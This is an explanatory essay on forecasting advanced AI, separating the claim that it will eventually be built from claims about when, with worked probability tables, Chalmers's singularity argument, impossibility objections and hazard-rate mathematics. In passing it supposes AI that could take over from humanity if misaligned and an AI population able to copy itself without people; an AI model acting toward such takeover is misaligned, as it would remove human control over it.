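# Whether advanced AI will arrive and when: two claims and what depends on each

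## The eventual claim and the timing claim

"Advanced AI" covers several milestones. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The eventual claim is that people will someday build advanced AI. A timing claim adds a date, for example that people will build it by 2035, or that there is a 40% chance they will have built it by then. Many people are nearly certain of the eventual claim, and some of them are just as sure of a timing claim for that reason, although a timing claim needs its own evidence.

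The two claims often appear in the same sentence. For example, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 note from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, lists among the group's beliefs that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built and might be built soon". The group uses "will" for the eventual claim but only "might" for the timing claim.

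Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Olav, both think there is a 95% chance that AGI will arrive some day. Ruth's median date is 2032 and Olav's is 2120. Their full views might be as follows.

| Probability that AGI has arrived | Ruth | Olav |
|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2030 | 33% | 1% |
| by the end of 2032 | 50% | 2% |
| by the end of 2040 | 76% | 6% |
| by the end of 2060 | 88% | 17% |
| by the end of 2120 | 93% | 50% |
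| at any time | 95% | 95% |

They both give a 95% chance that AGI will eventually arrive, but their probabilities for 2040 differ by 70 points. They disagree only about the dates, and no argument about the bottom row alone could settle that. If a philosopher persuaded both of them to go from 95% to 99% on the eventual claim, each could put the extra four points in the twenty-third century and leave every other row unchanged. Someone who hears only "95%" from each of them cannot tell whether to expect AGI before a child now starting primary school has left it, or after nearly everyone now living has died.

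### Which milestone

Ruth and Olav have the same event in mind, but real forecasters are often predicting different events, and then their dates can't be compared.

The term AGI alone has several definitions, some more demanding than others. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper proposes measuring ten equally weighted abilities with the kind of test batteries that psychologists use on people. Other forecasters require AI to match the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which is much harder than matching a well-educated adult.

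The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effects on the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer version of the definition lists three ways to qualify: AI that could by itself do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition; AI that could do the work of most full-time jobs, or work that accounts for more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people; or a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than AGI. A system that sped up a few important sciences and was mediocre at everything else might transform the world without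 being general. This looseness also makes the term vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions and found them all somewhat ambiguous. One depended on "radical" changes in welfare, wealth or power without indicating what would count as radical.

Superintelligence is the highest of these milestones. Karnofsky, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

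The choice among such definitions can change a forecast date by more than most arguments about AI do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between milestones that sound nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages a capability may pass through: a system with the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that made it; products and workplaces adopt it; and its effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. After American factories first adopted electricity,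 the productivity gains took two to four decades to appear, though Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for software, which spreads much faster.

By a loose enough definition, AGI has already arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that on some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while on others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Anyone who uses a definition that existing systems already meet should assign the eventual claim a probability of 100% and has no arrival date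 left to predict.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, tries to avoid the word "AGI" for this reason and proposes a milestone with a more definite meaning, a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems with enough chips, robots and power plants to go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and expects many of the people who say that AGI is already here to find that forecast absolutely crazy. If they do, the vagueness of "AGI" has made it hard to see a large disagreement about the next decade.

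### Milestones without a sharp edge

A forecast can be useful before anyone has defined its terms precisely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers see it from below and talk about what it will be like to climb inside it, and then above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze, which gradually thickens and then thins again. No single step takes them into the cloud, but at some point they are plainly in it, and later they are plainly above it. The idea of the cloud is useful to them on the ground, where they can plan to bring ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view from the top. It is much less useful in the haze at the edge, where they can argue about whether they are inside yet. In Ord's analogy, superintelligence is the clear air above the cloud, and current systems are already in the haze at its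 edge.

Ord's own forecasts are for transformative AI, which he describes through examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its aims were not the ones people intended), that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* objected that these examples differ a lot and are each as vague as AGI, so people will argue over them too when the time comes. Ord accepted both points, but replied that he wants to know by when work on AI risk has to be finished, and that no precise definition he knows of tracks that deadline. A checkable definition, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, makes forecasters estimate how hard the last 1% is, including jobs that people might keep for reasons of legal responsibility, which have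 little to do with what he cares about.

Ord's position seems stronger for planning, and the reader's for settling a bet. How much the vagueness matters depends on the claim. If people could reasonably disagree by four or five years about when a milestone was passed, it is hard to assert or deny with confidence that it will be passed by 2028. The same vagueness barely affects the 88-year gap between Ruth's median and Olav's, and it doesn't affect the eventual claim at all.

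### The arrival date and its probabilities

Once someone has named a milestone, a little notation makes the relation between the two claims exact. Let T be the date on which the milestone arrives, with T = ∞ if it never does. Let F(t) be the probability that it has arrived by date t:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

Each column of the table above lists some values of F. F never falls as t increases, because whatever has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2060. It approaches a limit, the probability that T is finite, and the eventual claim is about that limit. Ruth and Olav both put it at 0.95. The remaining 0.05 is their never-share, the probability that the milestone never arrives. A timing claim is about the value of F at a stated date, such as F(2040) = 0.76.

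The eventual claim must be at least as probable as any timing claim, because AGI by 2040 is one way for AGI to arrive eventually. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a probability of 60% must give at least 60% to AGI ever arriving. For the same reason, someone who gives a 40% probability to AGI never arriving can't give more than 60% to its arriving by any date, however remote.

The converse does not hold, because a limit of 0.95 is compatible with any value of F(2040) from 0 to 0.95. Even complete certainty that AGI will come, a limit of 1, is consistent with F(2100) = 0. Getting from the limit to a probability at a given date requires a further premise about how fast the probability accumulates. Forecasters usually express this as a hazard rate, the chance per year that AGI arrives given that it has not arrived yet.

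A timing claim need not favour an early date or assign a probability of 50% or more. Karnofsky's main forecast in 2016 was a probability of at least 10% for transformative AI within 20 years. In the notation this is F(2036) ≥ 0.10, which leaves open whether the remaining probability falls in the 2040s, in the 2400s, or on "never". A timing claim does need a specific date, which "soon" does not give. Ord cites an observation by Helen Toner, a writer on AI policy, that "long timelines" once meant no sign of AGI within 30 years, whereas many people now known for long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20.

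The eventual claim also depends on which milestone is meant. If superintelligence can do everything that AGI can, then the probability that it arrives by any given date is at most the probability that AGI does, and the same holds for the probability that it ever arrives. A person can, without contradiction, be sure that AGI will arrive and doubt that anyone will ever build superintelligence.

### Medians, modes, intervals and the missing mean

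Strictly, a person's timeline is the whole of F. In conversation, people reduce it to one number, as in "I have a two-year timeline", but they could mean any of several numbers.

The median is the date at which F reaches 50%, and the mode is the single most likely year. For most forecasters the mode comes before the median, because the probability peaks early and then declines over many decades. Ruth's most likely year might be 2029, with 12% of her probability in it, even though she gives only a 22% chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of that year. Reporting that she "predicts 2029" would be misleading, because she thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by then. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared its old mode, the 2027 of the scenario's title, with a newer median, and so reported a larger postponement than the forecasters had made.

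An 80% interval runs from the date at which F reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%. Ruth's might run from 2028 to 2075. Unlike any single year, the interval shows that Ruth, whose median is 2032, still gives a one in ten chance that advanced AI will arrive after 2075 or never.

*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short post of 30 April 2026 on the forum LessWrong, explains that any probability on "never" makes the mean arrival date infinite or undefined. To compute a mean, one multiplies each possible date by its probability and adds up the results. If "never" is treated as an infinite date, even a 5% chance of it makes the total infinite, and if it is not a date, there is nothing to multiply. The conditional mean avoids this problem by counting only the cases in which AGI does arrive, but it can also mislead. Suppose someone gives 50% to 2030, 45% to 2130 and 5%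 to never. The median is 2030, but the conditional mean is (0.50 × 2030 + 0.45 × 2130) / 0.95, or about 2077, a year in which this person is sure that AGI will not arrive.

The post guesses that most people mean the median, since the main forecasting sites and surveys define their questions that way. One reader replied that they usually think of the mode, which makes timelines look shorter. There is no median if the never-share is above 50%. Even a never-share above 10% leaves the 80% interval without an upper end, because F never reaches 90%. A forecaster whose never-share is above 50% can still give a median "if it happens at all", but a listener who misses that condition will wrongly think the forecaster expects advanced AI to arrive.

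### Claims with a condition attached

"If it happens at all" is only one of the conditions that forecasters attach to their dates. Others include "if research continues", "if governments do not step in" and "on current trends", and forecasters often leave them unstated. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not been very clear about its conditions. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. From that update on, all of the group's dates are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement, which they say could be ended by a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter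 credit, a public backlash or regulation.

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster needs a probability for the condition, C, and a second forecast for the case in which it fails:

P(T ≤ t) = P(T ≤ t | C) × P(C) + P(T ≤ t | not C) × P(not C)

Suppose there is a 70% chance that no government seriously slows work on AGI before 2035. If the chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% without such a slowdown and 10% with one, the overall chance is (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.1), or 45%. That is 15 points lower than the chance without a slowdown. A slowdown in the 2030s would mostly postpone AGI, and only a permanent stop can make the eventual claim false, so the chance that AGI ever arrives might be 97% without a slowdown and 90% with one. The overall chance is then about 95%, two points lower than without a slowdown. A condition that matters a great deal to a timing claim may therefore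 matter little to the eventual claim.

When someone adds the condition "if research continues" to the eventual claim, its effect depends on how long research is assumed to continue. Assuming another ten years of research does little to support the claim. Assuming that research continues for as long as it takes rules out most of the ways in which AGI might never arrive, so it is easy to be nearly certain that AGI will arrive in the cases that remain. Anyone who asserts the eventual claim without a condition still has to estimate how likely research is to stop for good.

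## Arguments that advanced AI will eventually be built

Anyone who thinks people will someday build advanced AI must believe that they can and that nothing will permanently stop them. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separated these beliefs more carefully than most writers. He was examining the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation of machines could design a cleverer one. Chalmers restated the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which premise is false.

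He distinguishes three levels. "AI" in his paper means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, which is close to AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, and this is what he means by superintelligence. The argument is then:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
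2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that keeps beings who can create intelligent systems from doing so, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention. The case for AGI needs only premise 1, but the case for superintelligence needs all three premises, so it can fail in more ways.

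All four lines contain a phrase about time, which Chalmers defines loosely. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means within the sum of the three periods. He says the precise values are not too important, and that he chose centuries to make the prediction conservative. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030.

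In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the probability of its arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He was cautious because he thought that the main obstacle was software and that nobody had yet come close to finding the right algorithms. His forecast is separate from the argument and doesn't follow from premise 1, which would still be true if human-level AI arrived in 2300.

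In Chalmers's argument, "before long" refers to a period of centuries, which readers can easily miss. A critic's account of a talk in which Chalmers presented the argument, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the first premise as "There will soon be AI". The word "soon" may have been Chalmers's or the critic's, but most people would take it to mean within their own lifetimes.

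### Brains and evolution as evidence

Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first concerns brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long. If they emulate it, there will be AI. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

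Only the middle premise includes a timeframe. The first premise is about biology, and the third is close to a definition, because Chalmers counts whatever reproduces human behaviour closely enough as AI. He supports the middle premise with two claims, that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. The first claim has no timeframe, and the second gives the direction of progress but not its speed. Together they are good reasons to think that people could eventually emulate a brain, but much weaker reasons to think that people could do it within any particular number of centuries.

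In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which responds to 26 commentaries, Chalmers later estimated how fast brain emulation might progress. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, had suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers thinks it more than likely that by the end of this century people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allows a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its environment, which gives a date of about 2300. He admits that these are seat-of-the-pants estimates and not science. A sceptic could add five hundred years to that date and still accept that the brain is a machine.

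His second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it too, and much faster, because they can plan. But "faster" is relative to the hundreds of millions of years that evolution took. A process ten thousand times as fast as one that took 500 million years would still take 50,000 years.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a different problem in their commentary. Even if intelligence evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how hard it was would live on one of those planets, so its evolution on Earth can't by itself show that it was easy. Chalmers largely accepts the point. He thinks the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is still some evidence that it evolves easily, but he now gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on emulation.

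Emulation is less helpful for premise 2. That premise is based on the claim that the first AI will probably come from an "extendible" method, one that its users can easily improve. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Emulation on its own is not, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Chalmers answers that emulated brains running on fast hardware would help people to find an extendible method. He bases "soon after" on how quickly new computer products have become obsolete so far.

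Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it holds, every system can design a successor that is better by at least some fixed margin, and enough of these steps lead to superintelligence. If returns diminish instead, so that a 10% gain leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never gets much above 21%, however many generations there are. Chalmers notes that the argument, a mathematical induction, does not show that superintelligence would come "soon after" AI+. To show that, he needs a further premise, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

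### From "possible" to "will be built"

An argument that advanced AI is possible doesn't by itself support the claim that it will eventually be built, because many possible things, such as a pyramid a kilometre high, never get made. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a general principle that would supply the missing step, the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

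The conjecture rests on the idea that neglected technologies become easier to develop while people work on other things. Instruments improve and general understanding grows, until even a tiny effort is enough or someone reaches the same capability by an indirect route. On this view, research funding and priorities affect when people obtain a capability, but not whether they do. The conjecture can therefore support the claim that advanced AI will eventually be built, but it doesn't help predict the date. Bostrom compares predictions of this kind to predicting a traveller's progress. An hour after she sets out, it may be very hard to tell where she is, yet predictable that she will have reached her destination after five hours.

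The conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with indefinitely long effort, or people might never develop it even though research continued. According to Bostrom, that level of difficulty would have to come from something like an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody could develop by trial and error or by testing its components separately. A very long series of hard but feasible steps would not be enough, because it would only take time.

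He thinks such barriers are unlikely to block every technology that could radically change the human condition. That is a good reply for his subject, which includes biotechnology and nanotechnology, but the claim that advanced AI will eventually be built would fail if the barriers blocked AI alone. A better reply for AI is that there are several routes to it and that machine learning routinely proceeds by trial and error.

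Even if the conjecture is true, superintelligence might never be built. The conjecture applies only as long as research continues, and, as Bostrom also points out, obtaining a capability is different from using it. People might learn how to build superintelligence and then decide not to.

He asks people who doubt that future technologies will arrive whether they doubt that the technologies are feasible at all, even in 200 or 10,000 years, or doubt only the timescale. Someone who answers "not in 50 years, but probably in 10,000" has accepted the eventual claim and disagrees only about timing. Some people, though, do think the technologies will never be developed.

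### Is the mind beyond any machine?

The older objections are about the nature of the mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought is not a matter of following rules for manipulating symbols. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that both views allow the brain to be a mechanical system, and that his argument does not require AI to be a computer program of any kind. If Dreyfus is right, engineers can use networks of simple units that work below the level of symbols, as today's neural networks do. If Penrose is right, they can build devices that exploit the same quantum processes.

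If Penrose is right, scientists would first have to discover the processes he proposes and then learn to engineer them, so the probability of AGI might stay near zero for a century or more. The probability that AGI is ever built would fall much less.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that human minds may be able to do what no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can, and that a system limited to ordinary computation cannot create one that exceeds those limits. Chalmers sees little reason to think that people have this ability. If they do, it presumably comes from natural processes that engineers could also use. If they don't, the limits of ordinary computation already include everything from mice to Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think they exclude systems much more intelligent than people.

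John Searle objects that even a complete emulation of a brain might lack a mind or any understanding. In his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. The usual definitions of AGI also concern what a system can do, so the claim that advanced AI will eventually be built doesn't depend on whether Searle is right about understanding.

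The objection these replies leave unanswered is a strong form of dualism, which holds that something non-physical influences the brain and that nobody can copy or create it. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this version. He does not regard the question as entirely settled, which is a reason to assign this version a small part of the probability that advanced AI will never be built.

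### Complex systems and missing mathematics

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in a 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible, and their argument does not appeal to anything non-physical. They defend it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). They argue that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a program can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can obtain an adequate model of that system. They hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system, an organism embedded in a natural and social environment, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

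The technical part of the argument centres on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The paper's example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But one gain and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round.

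Machine learning has a related weakness. Developers judge a trained system by its performance on sample data, which is a reliable guide only if the situations it later handles come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the distribution of situations in human life is always changing, so no sample is adequate.

This is a good argument that past performance gives no guarantee, but a much weaker argument that advanced AI is impossible, because a system can succeed without a guarantee. People have no such guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to novel situations without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. They are also materialists, so on their own view at least one kind of physical system has this ability. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model, so it is doubtful that people would need to model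 the brain mathematically to build another such system.

Their reply to the emulation argument has a similar problem. They point out that simulating a brain from fundamental physics would require specifying the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This seems right, but Chalmers's argument needs only an emulation that reproduces approximate patterns of behaviour, and his own estimates are about simulating cells. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of the brain and could not forecast an open environment. A living person's brain also follows only one trajectory, and people forecast such environments poorly, yet a machine that did as well as a person would be AGI.

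*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, an article on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques. It argues that they do not rule out other kinds of theory, and that a perfect model of the mind may not be necessary. Smith's own comments in the University at Buffalo's announcement of the book (2022) fit this reading. He said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics of greater significance than the invention of the calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." But mathematicians did invent the calculus, even though that might have looked unlikely in 1500. If AGI requires a bigger advance, that would be a strong reason to expect it late, but a weaker reason to expect that it will never arrive.

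The 2026 paper also argues against using benchmark scores as evidence of general intelligence. It cites an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of them, as well as signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Landgrebe and Smith concede that defects in particular tests can't prove that no machine will ever achieve AGI, and that models make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to resist contamination. But they predict that tests with constantly renewed, unfamiliar material will show that machines cannot cope with novelty. Steady progress on such tests would count against this part of their case.

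### Is learning human behaviour intractable?

A second group of critics claims to have proved that no one could find an algorithm for human thought by learning from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so that such an algorithm exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect samples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She only has to find, with some non-negligible probability, a program whose choices are human-like slightly more often than chance. They argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow so quickly with the complexity of the situations that no realistic resources would be enough.

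The proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples from an unknown source and is promised that either a small, efficient program predicts the source perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this problem is intractable, given the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat guessing, the first case would hold, and if not, the second. She would then have an efficient solution to an intractable problem, so the method cannot exist.

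Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the word "samples". Ingenia set out to learn from samples of human behaviour, but to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, her method would have to work on samples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that look nothing like human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured (a person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess), and a method could exploit that structure while failing on arbitrary data. The proof therefore shows that no method learns everything, which computer scientists already knew.

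Guerzhoy adds that the proof doesn't depend on the data being about people, so it would also show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Computers have done this since 2012. The proof would even show that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) draws a similar lesson from an older theorem by Blum and Rivest. They proved that deciding whether a certain neural network with just two hidden units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the cases people meet in practice are hard. But the paper adds that the existence of a network with the right settings is no general reason to expect training to find those settings with realistic resources.

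Guerzhoy does not prove that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But anyone who claims to have proved something impossible has to show that the proof works, and van Rooij and colleagues' proof seems to fail.

Van Rooij and colleagues apply their argument mainly to the short run, "the next few decades or so", in which they call human-like AI astronomically unlikely. This disputes a claim about timing. But if the proof were sound, it would rule out learning from human behaviour permanently, because an astronomically long search would still be infeasible in the twenty-fifth century. Emulation would remain an option, since it starts from the structure of the brain rather than from samples of what people do.

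### War, loss of interest and prohibition

The arguments so far concern whether people could build advanced AI. Chalmers thinks defeaters are a more serious obstacle than any of them. The account published by IEET interprets "absent defeaters" as "absent anything that may get in the way", which would reduce the argument to the nearly empty claim that AI will arrive unless something prevents it. Chalmers defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops people who are already able to build AI from doing so. If humans cannot find the right algorithms, that is a reason to reject premise 1, not a defeater. He admits that the distinction is unclear in some cases, such as a shortage of resources.

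A temporary defeater, like a slowdown, only postpones AGI. A nuclear war might set technology back by centuries, but if the survivors rebuilt, their descendants could still build AGI. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity survives but that makes rebuilding civilisation permanently impossible. Extinction, however, would be permanent. He cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees's view that its chance of surviving the twenty-first century is no better than even. These estimates can't simply be counted toward the probability that AGI is never built, because some of the risk comes from superintelligent machines, which would have to exist before they could cause a disaster.

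The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected to Chalmers's argument by suggesting two ways a catastrophe could prevent superintelligence. He suggested that if superintelligence is likely, then simulated people will greatly outnumber others, and we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we produced a superintelligence that could threaten them. Chalmers answers that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to their creators. Prinz also suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may destroy us before we build superintelligence. Chalmers replies that they may or may not, and that he is satisfied with a conclusion that holds absent defeaters. The reply is fair, since that is all he set out to prove, but it does not defend the unconditional claim that advanced AI will eventually be built.

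Chalmers considers loss of interest and prohibition the most likely defeaters, but either would have to be very thorough to prevent advanced AI. If most people lost interest in AI, the few who remained interested could still develop it. A prohibition would have to meet the conditions Bostrom sets for giving up any technology: enough people must come to want one, it must leave no country or underground movement able to continue, and it must last for tens of thousands of years.

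Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether their government might try to prevent AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. This is evidence of one country's likely attitude, but it doesn't rule out an agreement among several. Bostrom also describes a scenario in which a very stable political system, supported by much greater powers of surveillance, chooses to keep things as they are and technological development stops for a very long time.

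### With and without "absent defeaters"

With the clause attached, the claim that advanced AI will eventually be built amounts to the claim that people can build it. The evidence that they can build AGI is good, because brains already do what AGI would have to do and there are several ways to try to match them. People might still be unable to build AGI if the mind is non-physical, if there is a barrier that nobody can get past in small steps, or if it requires mathematics that nobody will ever find. Together, these possibilities seem to lower the probability by a few percentage points. The probability of superintelligence should be lowered by more, because it also depends on something like the proportionality thesis.

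Without the clause, the probability has to be lower. Let A be the claim that people are capable of building AGI, and N the claim that no permanent defeater comes first. Then

P(AGI ever arrives) = P(A) × P(N | A)

Someone who gives A 97% and a permanent defeater 10% should give the plain eventual claim about 87%. Someone with the same confidence in A can reach Ruth and Olav's 95% only if they put the chance of a permanent defeater at about 2% or less. Neither Chalmers's argument nor the completion conjecture supports a figure that low, so it has to come from views about war, politics and extinction.

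Confidence that AGI will ever arrive also has to come partly from views about timing. Suppose the risk of extinction from causes other than AI were as high as Leslie's 30%, spread evenly over five centuries. The chance of such an extinction would be about 0.4% before Ruth's median date of 2032 and about 6.5% before Olav's, 2120. If they agree about these risks and about what people are capable of building, Olav should be less confident than Ruth that AGI will ever arrive, because his timeline leaves much more time for something else to happen first.

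## How hazard rates connect yearly chances to eventual arrival

Ruth and Olav disagree only about how fast the probability of AGI builds up, which the hazard rate describes. The hazard rate is the chance that AGI will arrive in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. Ruth thinks there is an 11% chance that AGI will arrive in 2030 and a 22% chance that it will arrive before then. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, her chance for that year rises to 11/78, or about 14%.

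Demographers and medical statisticians use hazard rates to study deaths, marriages and job changes, and the same mathematics applies to any event that people wait for.

### Adding up the hazard

If the hazard is 10% every year, the chance that AGI has not arrived is 90% after one year, 81% after two (90% of 90%) and 73% after three. Each year removes a tenth of the remaining chance, so the drops get smaller. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each year without AGI gives the survival probability S(t), the chance that it has not arrived by time t. This also works if the hazard changes from year to year.

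Exponentials turn this long product into a sum. Over a very short period dt, the chance that AGI does not arrive is 1 − h dt, which is almost exactly exp(−h dt). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the chance of getting through every short period up to t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(x) dx)

Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of lecture notes from Princeton, reaches the same formula by starting from the probability density f(t), which is the rate at which F(t) increases. The hazard is this density divided by the probability that the event has not happened yet:

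h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Since S falls as fast as F rises, h(t) is also the rate at which −log S(t) increases. Adding up those increases from time 0, when S is 1, gives −log S(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(x) dx, which is the formula again.

At a rate of 10% a year, the formula gives a survival probability of 90.5% after one year instead of 90%, because the rate applies to the remaining probability, which shrinks during the year. The difference hardly matters for rates of a few per cent.

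The integral is the summed hazard, H(t). It can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. A summed hazard of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance that AGI has arrived, 0.69 means 50%, 1 means 63%, and 4.6 means 99%. Over short periods the summed hazard and the probability are nearly equal, so adding up small yearly chances for a few years gives approximately the right probability.

Eventual arrival is certain if and only if H(t) grows without limit, which drives S(t) toward zero. If H(t) instead levels off at a finite total, the probability that advanced AI never arrives is exp(−total). The claim that it will eventually arrive therefore depends on the total hazard over all future time, while a claim about timing depends on how much of that hazard comes before a given date.

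Ruth and Olav both have a never-share of 5%, so the total hazard in each forecast must be ln 20, or about 3.0. The table gives the average yearly hazards that their forecasts imply.

| Period | Ruth | Olav |
|---|---|---|
| 2031–2032 | 14.6% | 0.5% |
| 2033–2040 | 9.2% | 0.5% |
| 2041–2060 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 2061–2120 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Summed hazard by the end of 2060 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Summed hazard over the whole future | 3.0 | 3.0 |

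If AGI has not arrived by 2060, Ruth and Olav will give it almost the same yearly chance for the following sixty years. But the years up to 2060 will account for more than two thirds of Ruth's total and very little of Olav's.

### A constant hazard

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Then H(t) = ht and S(t) = exp(−ht). At 1% a year, the chance that AGI has arrived is 9.5% after 10 years, 39% after 50 and 63% after 100. The median arrival time is 69 years, and the probability reaches 99% after about 460 years. Adding up the yearly chances would wrongly give 100% after 100 years.

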